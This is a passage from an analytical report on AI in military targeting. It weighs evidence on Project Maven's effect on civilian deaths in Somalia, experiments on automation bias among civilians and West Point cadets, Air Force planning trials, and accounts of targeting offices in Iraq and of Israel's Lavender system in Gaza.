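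These tasks suit AI better than choosing targets does, because a false alarm does much less harm. A classifier with a precision of 15 percent would be terrible for choosing what to bomb. If it only warned of civilians, most of its warnings would still be false, but a false warning would only cause a delay, and some of the correct ones would save lives. The danger is that people start to ignore the warnings, as analysts in Somalia did with Maven's flickering boxes.

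Some of Maven's staff believe that using it earlier would have prevented deaths. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul, conducted without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The crew had followed an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken the water containers he was loading for explosives. Software might well have detected the children who came up to the car just before the strike. It would have been less likely to prevent the original mistake, because recognising a car and containers would not have shown what the containers held or whom the driver worked for.

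Another member of the team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Maven's scores show that this isn't true in general. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but don't say how. Lewis's list is a fair answer. Kraus raises the harder objection that cheaper and faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk.

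### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is one of the few places where results can be examined. Manson found that Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of Shabibi's analysis on the website of Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, uses that date to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, and the deaths per strike in the table are calculated from them.

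| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which is the part of the increase most relevant to accuracy.

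The counts depend on how Airwars compiles them. *Back Again* (2023), a study of strikes on the armed group al-Shabaab, describes the sources: American and Somali news media, US military statements, human rights groups, official replies to information requests and Somali posts on Twitter. US Africa Command had claimed 245 of the study's 329 likely airstrikes. The evidence for a single incident can be thin. Airwars (2018) records, from a single source, a strike in the town of El Adde that reportedly wounded a woman and several children. Airwars grades the harm as contested and lists the number of deaths as unknown.

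Official casualty figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. The command's internal documents listed seven allegations, involving at least 18 civilians killed or wounded, from the first half of 2019 alone. Acknowledgement can also come late. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, made public in August 2026, on attacks in Yemen the year before.

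Anyone who counts civilian deaths must decide who was a civilian, as the targeting staff had to. The Intercept (2019) found that the military had classed one man killed in Somalia as a terrorist although it apparently did not consider him associated with al-Shabaab. In figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Suchman reproduces, 724 of the 3,341 people killed by drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015 are listed as children or other civilians, 52 as high-value targets and 2,565 only as "other". Depending on how many of those 2,565 were civilians, the civilian share of the dead could be anywhere from 22 to 98 percent.

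Even if the Somali counts are right, Maven may not explain them, because several other things changed at about the time it arrived. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner, an investigator at Amnesty International, told Democracy Now! that this replaced a rule requiring forces to be nearly certain before a strike that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Looser rules alone could explain both the additional strikes and the higher toll per strike.

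The increase in strikes had also begun before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Nearly all of Trump's first year had passed before Maven could have had any effect.

The analysis starts its "after" period when Maven reached the base, but analysts there stopped using it for a time. They resumed after a contractor worked alongside them and adjusted how the system displayed detections. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven.

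The numbers are also so small that a gap as wide as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear by chance in roughly a quarter of such comparisons, even if the risk of a strike harming civilians had not changed. A different starting point can reverse the result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars' totals of 67 strikes and ground operations with 59 to 157 civilian deaths under Bush and Obama, and 276 with 134 to 174 under Trump. That is about one to two deaths per action in the earlier period and about half a death in the later one. This longer comparison is also flawed because it mixes airstrikes with raids and covers a period of very different tactics.

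Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The analysis therefore does not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, although its headline suggests it did. For Somalia, it supports the more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion matters because supporters have claimed such benefits for years. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about the findings, a spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war.

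### Better strikes, and more of them

A classifier can become more accurate while the number of mistakes rises, because it may be used more often. If better software had cut the share of mistaken strikes in Somalia from 10 percent to 5 percent, and there were 64 strikes before the change and 153 after, the number of mistaken strikes would still have risen from about six to about eight. A supporter could truthfully say that the software had halved the error rate, even if more people had died by mistake.

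This is likely to matter more as Maven grows. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check them was "quietly eroding". If 1 percent of proposed targets were wrong, errors would rise from 10 to 50 a day, and the error rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent to return to 10. Not every proposal leads to a strike, so the number of mistaken strikes depends on how many of these errors people catch.

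The harm from each error also varies. Manson told Hendrix that officials contrasted a war at sea, where a missed shot hits water, with a war in a city, where it hits civilians. A test score counts the two misses equally. Casualty counts reflect the difference but not its cause. A fall in deaths would be just as hard to interpret, because it might only mean fewer strikes.

A better study would follow particular strikes from the first detection to the people who died. Investigators would need to know which strikes used AI. The military itself may not know this, although Maven's data tags were supposed to make such questions easy to answer. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of Central Command said that computer vision had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman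 al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the officer had described.

Researchers could also compare places where the rules changed at the same time but Maven arrived at different times. Parts of Yemen became an area of active hostilities in the same month as parts of Somalia, so Yemen would be an obvious choice if the Pentagon disclosed when, or whether, forces there began to use Maven. Or commanders could give new software to some units a few months before others and publish the results for both groups.

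Less public information about US airstrikes in Somalia is available since Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) takes its total from the command's own count up to the end of November.

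## Experiments and surveys on people who receive machine advice

The fourth assumption is that a person who approves strikes controls them. Whether that assumption is true depends partly on how often approvers notice the software's mistakes. Psychologists can measure this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

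Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of error. An officer who approves a strike on a flour warehouse because the software marked it as an arms depot makes an error of commission. An officer who overlooks a school because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

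If a machine is right 95 percent of the time and a person is right 70 percent of the time, the person should usually defer to the machine, even though its advice will sometimes be wrong. Following advice that turns out to be wrong is therefore not always a bias.

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known early experiment, using a simple flight simulation. Volunteers who monitored the instruments with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong instructions even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studied interfaces for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, warned in 2004 that operators tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has given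 them a solution, especially when time is short.

In other experiments, people trusted machines too little. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which people looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs preferred their own answers to those of a more accurate computer aid. In another, people who saw an algorithm make a forecasting mistake lost more trust in it than people who saw a human make the same mistake lost in the human.

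When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance more finely. If *A* is a person's first estimate, *R* the machine's recommendation and *B* the final estimate, the weight of advice is (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*). Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill four civilians, the software estimates 14, and the officer settles on seven. The weight is 3/10, or 0.3, which is also the typical average in such studies. In an experiment with 89 people who judged the mix of colours in a display, Love and colleagues found that most took a weighted average of the two estimates. Someone deciding whether to approve a strike can't do this, because the only options are to fire or not to fire.

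### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were directing an armed drone over 12 places, some occupied by enemies and others by civilians. They also showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In the scenario, any enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so sparing everyone was not a safe choice.

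In each round, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, one after another, for about two-thirds of a second each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. Participants then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but it did not actually analyse the pictures. It disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right.

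The researchers ran the experiment with students in a laboratory and then with American adults online.

| | 135 students | 423 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed answer after the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Changed answer after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants went against their first identification in 62 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. The falls in accuracy of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over the whole task, accuracy fell by roughly half as much.

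The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box, compared with 68 percent for the humanoid. This matters because officers who use Maven see boxes and text rather than a humanoid robot.

When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was not evidence that they were right. An officer who feels surer of a target because the software "confirmed" it may be making the same mistake.

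The word "overtrust" in the title needs qualifying, because participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right and so could not discover that its advice was random. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believes that a partner is better at a task has good reason to defer. The experiment shows that people readily assume an untested machine is competent. That is still a serious problem for targeting, where officers may never learn who was in a building they approved as a target.

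The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether participants would have deferred to a colleague just as often. Although they believed that lives were at stake in the story, the task tested their memory for a symbol. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to resemble real target identification.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment that did include human advisers. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, split evenly between Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

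After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

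People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This is much lower than the figures for the robot, partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. With two possible answers and advice that was right about half the time, the adviser would have disagreed in about half of the rounds. If nearly all the changes came after a disagreement, people changed their answer in a little under half of those rounds.

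People changed more of their answers after advice from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the algorithm more often. They seem to have thought that a program still in development was safer to trust than an analyst still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Their main finding was that the predicted chance of someone changing an answer on an algorithm's advice rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the index to 25 percent in the middle, then fell to 16 percent at the top. They compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

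These differences are modest, and the top of the curve depends on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. A more useful result is that among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at telling when to change. Their accuracy in using advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

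### Do cadets do better?

The earlier survey tested members of the public, who don't authorize air strikes. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft.

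| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Think AI is more accurate than humans (percentage who agree minus percentage who disagree) | −7 | +27 |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training. The young civilians made almost no distinction between the two.

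Military training may explain the gap, since all cadets study the basics of AI, take courses on warfighting and expect to use such systems in combat. But the practice scores suggest that skill may explain it instead. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, while a cadet who can recognise the aircraft has a reason to refuse it. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

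The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets all attended a selective American academy, and 44.6 percent of those invited took part. Once the researchers accounted for group membership, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The study gives some reason to expect future officers to be more careful than civilians, but it doesn't show which part of their education, if any, makes them so.

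Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would suggest that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. The figure is hard to interpret because they seem to have included rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer: the number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. If so, they counted participants as averse to algorithms for keeping a correct answer that the advice matched.

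### Whether people can check the advice

The most important difference between these experiments may be whether people could still see the evidence. In the robot experiment, the symbol had disappeared before the robot spoke, and people usually deferred to it. In the easy aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, and even the young civilians followed wrong advice in fewer than one in five cases.

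A medical experiment supports this explanation. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 169 psychology students sorted pictures of imaginary tissue samples by whether they had more dark cells or more light ones. Half of the students had help from an AI that classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly but misclassified the other ten, in which one particular colour had the narrowest majority. These students misclassified 2.2 of those ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for students working alone. The assisted students still overruled the bad advice nearly eight times out of ten, because they could see the cells themselves.

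This fits the earlier argument that a careful approver with no independent information adds very little. An officer looking at a clear picture of a tank may well notice that the software has labelled it a truck. When the software classifies a man as a member of an armed group because of his phone records, the officer has nothing comparable to look at and is in a position closer to that of the people who had to remember a symbol.

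### Planning with and without AI

Armed forces have also compared staff who plan with AI to staff who plan without it. The best-known public trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, held in Las Vegas. The second, in July 2025, was about choosing aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The third, in September, covered broader problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or moving aircraft whose base had been damaged.

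| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of people | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Speed of software | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Under one minute |
| Quality of people's plans | About the same as the software's | 48% workable |
| Quality of software's plans | About the same as people's | 97% workable for the best tool |

The software was much faster in both trials. Breaking Defense (2025) reported times for DASH 2 that work out to about 400 times faster per plan. The results on quality are less clear. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was as accurate as people after two weeks of development. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, as saying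 that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

The DASH 3 scores come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force is developing this kind of software, and it also judged which plans were workable. The account's headline comparison is between the best of several tools and the people's overall result, and the best of several will usually look better than the average.

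The conditions also favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of material to absorb beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company whose tool scored 97 percent had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the guidance in a form its software could use. Ohlund also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and that drafting plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

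Even so, the result is impressive. Real staff also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that can draw on all 20 pages would help them. A lieutenant who took part was sceptical at first but came to see the software's drafts as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a good place to start.

These trials provide less evidence about whether people control the result. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. One tool's solutions were 70 percent valid before a proposed fix. At that rate, about 90 of every 300 would be faulty. Nobody could check them all, so the software would have to choose which few to show the commander. To test control, researchers could insert faulty plans among the good ones and count how many the staff caught. The published DASH results don't include such a count.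 Henley's report on a later two-week exercise, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again emphasises how much faster the process can become.

### What the public and officers accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for the study in January 2026. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people, with 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

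| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Recommends, and a person decides | Suggests safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

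In every country, people supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones. The weapon that acts by itself had the least support, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Most of the variation was between individuals, and only about 5 percent was between countries.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a person's general view of AI. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of how much people thought AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support. People who were readier to use military force were also more supportive. Surprisingly, so were people who saw greater risks in AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see AI as a powerful technology that their country must not leave to rivals, a view close to the fifth assumption.

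Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions were almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but they predicted opposition to the weapon that acts by itself. Campaigners for a ban on such weapons can therefore point to real public unease. They would find less unease about software like Maven, as long as people believe an officer makes the decision.

The six questions differ in more than lethality and automation. For example, suggesting evacuation routes helps people escape, while disrupting communications attacks an enemy. The autonomous lethal example is also a "defense system", which probably sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to hunt for people.

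Surveys of the armed forces suggest a similar mixture of interest and caution. In *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, describes an experiment on trust in which members of the US military judged imaginary AI systems with varying features. Kahn and colleagues summarise this and a related survey of cadets as showing that respondents trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". In their own study, West Point cadets found AI more exciting and less sinister than young civilians did, but were more likely to call it dangerous.

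Survey answers about AI do not show how well people work with it. A person can sincerely support human oversight and still approve whatever the system recommends. Love and colleagues cite several studies in which people's stated trust in a machine poorly predicted how much they relied on it. Public confidence in AI is also not evidence that it is accurate. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, 46 percent of people agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, but the question did not specify which AI or which task.

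### Remedies and their tested effects

Training is the remedy governments mention most often. The West Point comparison is encouraging, but it did not test training, because nobody was randomly assigned to receive it. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a very short course could do harm if it moved officers from no knowledge of AI to a little, but this is also uncertain because the people in the middle of the curve had not taken a course. An army could cheaply find out whether training helps by giving its standard Maven course to some operators a month before others and testing both groups with wrong advice.

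Another proposal is to display how reliable the software is. In the nine-country experiment, describing an algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, which Kahn and colleagues see as a sign of good judgement. In real life it might be, but in the experiment the researchers chose correct and incorrect advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the label made people more compliant without helping them recognise correct advice. Displaying the software's error rate in similar conditions would be more useful, but these experiments did not test that. They also did not test displaying a score for each decision, like the 0.9 that an officer might mistake for a probability.

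Designers can also make people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. People in the robot and aircraft experiments did this, and many still abandoned their first answer. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much judging first helped. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance. They suggest trying the same approach with life-and-death decisions.

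A person's first judgement also becomes less independent after they have worked with the software for a while. In a second experiment, Vicente and Matute took the AI away after 60 samples, and the students who had used it kept making its characteristic mistakes. An analyst who has spent a year looking at Maven's boxes may likewise have learned to repeat its mistakes. Regular practice without the software, with answers checked against reliable evidence, might help prevent this.

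Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most promising measures help people verify the advice for themselves. It also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. In a targeting office, verification would require a second source and enough time to consult it, which would reduce the gain in speed.

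### From the laboratory to a targeting office

The experiments were short, and some used machines that were wrong far more often than any system an army would buy. The robot task had 12 rounds, and the cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes. In real use, an officer may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make approvers worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Long shifts would probably add to the problem, since checking a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it.

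The three studies of military tasks also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants always received advice or had no chance to change their answer, so the studies could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not alert them. In a targeting office, for example, staff might miss a family because no sensor detected them and the system gave no warning.

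The online participants earned $4.50 and the cadets earned a tiny course bonus. Real consequences could change behaviour in either direction. An officer who knows that a mistake will kill someone may check more carefully. But an officer who expects to take the blame for a failure, as in Elish's "moral crumple zones", may find it safer to follow the software than to explain why they overruled it. Crews also work under rules they did not choose. Before the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, for example, established practice favoured the automatic settings.

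Rank may matter most. The volunteers could disagree with a robot without consequences for themselves, but a captain who rejects a target may also be contradicting the analysts who checked it and delaying a colonel who wants 50 more by morning. If standing orders require staff to trust the software more than its record justifies, even an officer free of automation bias will approve bad targets. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with experiments on whole teams.

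## What observers and insiders report from targeting organisations

People who have worked in targeting offices can describe how rank, workload and standing orders affect decisions. One of the most detailed accounts predates armed forces' use of AI to propose targets.

### A task force in western Iraq

*Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes six months in 2007 and 2008 at the headquarters of a US special operations task force in Anbar, a province of western Iraq. Jon Lindsay, an academic, served there as a Navy reservist. The task force had about 400 people, and Navy SEALs, the navy's commandos, shaped its culture. During those six months it carried out more than 200 raids and took more than 300 prisoners.

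By then, local tribes in Anbar had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, and violence had fallen to its lowest level since the war began. The 30,000 marines in the province were focused on security and reconstruction. Lindsay's job was to work with the tribes, but the SEALs preferred raids. A separate chain of command let the task force choose its own missions.

This preference affected the information that came in. SEALs who ran informants asked mainly about suspected insurgents. The conversations often covered local politics too, but the SEALs left that out of their reports or stored it where colleagues could not see it. Junior staff watched hours of drone video and saved interesting clips in folders named after the current target. Nobody could search the clips by place, so they were of little use to an analyst with a different question. Technicians removed details from phone intercepts to protect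 the source, which also removed clues to the source's reliability.

Analysts drew diagrams of who was connected to whom. A line between two people might mean only that they were "associated", and phone records alone could make a delivery boy look like an insurgent. One analyst entered sheep as "persons" to track the ones a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons. This made sense for the analyst's purposes but would have confused anyone who used the data later.

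Finally, staff condensed the material into a few PowerPoint slides called a "target intelligence package". The slides introduced the suspect and helped to justify a raid, but left out most of the doubts that had come up earlier. The commander's aims were supposed to determine the targets, but the three units under the headquarters proposed people they were already pursuing, and headquarters wrote guidance to fit those proposals. Headquarters divided its "top ten" list evenly among the units to avoid seeming to favour one.

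The approval process did little to correct any of this. Units usually submitted their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time to object. If someone questioned the intelligence, the unit could reply that the raid would at least be good practice for Iraqi troops. The commander was more likely to refuse a raid because it was too dangerous for the Americans than because the evidence was weak. Much also depended on the legal adviser, since one looked for reasons to turn missions down and their successor looked for ways to approve them.

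### Why more information did not help

The task force's server held over a million files and gained 526 more on an average day, half of them duplicates. Every six months a new SEAL team arrived, moved the old files into folders with names like "Rob's stuff" and rebuilt much of the same material. Lindsay calls this effort "data friction", the historian Paul Edwards's term for the time, energy and attention it takes to collect, check and move data.

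Busy staff dealt with problems by fixing whatever the next raid needed. The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no column for the target's name and little information about results. To find out how often raids caught the intended person, someone would have had to collect incompatible files from several offices and match them by hand.

Prisoners could have revealed mistakes, but the SEALs disliked any suggestion that a prisoner might be innocent, because it reflected badly on everyone who had selected and captured him. The unit judged interrogations by how many prisoners were convicted. The names at the top of the target list when Lindsay's deployment began were still there when it ended.

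The staff wanted to win the war, and Lindsay does not accuse them of hiding failures. They were good at correcting mistakes that endangered the raiding party, because those were immediately obvious. But if they arrested the wrong man and his brother joined the insurgency, nobody at headquarters would have made the connection.

Maven might have solved some of these problems. Its founder, Drew Cukor, was infuriated by poor record-keeping in Afghanistan. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor once took a computer server to Kandahar by helicopter and found it useful only as a heater. With searchable video and tagged data, Lindsay's colleagues could have found old clips and traced reports to their sources. But they would still have lacked answers to questions that nobody had asked the informants. More data makes targeting more accurate only if someone uses it to look for mistakes, and a unit that wanted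 raids would probably have used a faster system to plan more of them.

Lindsay admits to a bias, as a reservist in charge of the work that the SEALs valued least. He observed one unit for six months and could not measure how its raids affected politics in Anbar. He suspects that drone strikes are easier to oversee than raids, because they leave digital records that many people can review. His evidence is strongest on how the office worked, which he saw every day and which official doctrine does not describe.

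### How people bent the rules in 2003

Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022), in *A choking(?) engine of war*, found that people changed the targeting process all the time during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Some scholars argue that modern targeting is so bureaucratic that the individuals in it hardly matter, and the invasion had seemed a good example. It had detailed rules, many lawyers and a process that could destroy a confirmed target in as little as 12 minutes.

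Some staff kept the operation moving fast by skipping steps meant to catch mistakes. Planners who matched aircraft to targets had expected to work a 12-hour shift but ended up covering all 24 hours. A senior legal adviser recalled that when ground troops needed urgent air support at night, aircraft often struck without anyone waking the adviser for a review. Staff who assessed damage fell so far behind that they began to assume which targets had been hit, based on mission reports and the weapons used. Aircraft sometimes attacked the same target again unnecessarily.

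Aircrews also had their own priorities. Many thought a mission had gone well if they came home with no bombs left. Some went "shopping" for targets, and some pressed controllers for "dump targets" such as abandoned vehicles.

On about 40 missions, Australian pilots refused to bomb targets that American commanders had given them, often because of the risk to civilians. One squadron leader said the refusals involved "all of us several times". This is good evidence for the fourth assumption, that a person who approves a strike controls it. But Australian forces had reviewed the targets separately, the pilots had their own rules of engagement, and their commanders sometimes prompted the refusals. An analyst whose only source is the software, and whose superior wants more targets, is in a much weaker position to refuse.

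The study relies mainly on official and academic "lessons learned" reports, which tend to record unusual events. It shows that people could skew the process towards more or less bombing, but not how often they did either.

### Lavender: the officers' account and the military's

Israeli officers have described a system under much greater pressure. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reported the testimony of six intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI that generated targets. They said the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war, officers could act on the list without examining the intelligence behind it. One said he spent about "20 seconds" on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. The military then often bombed the men at home at night, with their families there.

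According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Its training data included some civil defence workers. Ynetnews reported that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of the results, found them 90 percent accurate and approved the system for wide use.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer working 12-hour shifts could have checked all 37,000 in about 17 days. The check would have caught a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker.

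The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. In a longer statement (IDF, 2024, last updated on 19 October 2026), it calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and describes Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
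|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that marks suspected militants as potential targets | A database that connects existing intelligence about militants |
| What the analyst does | Often only confirms that the person is a man | Examines the intelligence independently, then needs another officer's approval |
| Weight of the output | Officers treated it "as if it were a human decision" | It can never be the only basis for a target |
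| Harm to civilians | A permissive policy, with strikes on family homes | A commander assesses each strike individually |
| Errors | About 10 percent | No figure, but the tools reduce the risk of error |

The two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. They are easier to reconcile on human review, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. Practice also differed greatly from doctrine in Lindsay's task force. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

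The officers are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what jobs they held or how much they saw, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims. Six people are less likely to all be mistaken or lying than one person is. But officers who go to a magazine that is critical of the war may be more troubled by what they did than their colleagues, and "20 seconds" is one person's estimate of his own habit. The IDF has an incentive to defend its conduct, and its statement does not give the time analysts spent on each person or the number of suggestions they rejected.

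### What has become clearer about Gaza

Some facts are now better established than they were in 2024. The IDF openly describes both systems and what it uses them for. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's own count of 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the whole 51-day war of 2014. In January 2026, after long disputing Gaza's casualty figures, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of about 70,000. Nobody has published how many of the dead were on Lavender's list, or how many of those were listed by mistake.

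Ben Daniel, who calls the campaign a genocide, argues that AI made killing on this scale possible. The article recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, as an Israeli newspaper later reported it. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. When Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. A month later, the army no longer had this shortage.

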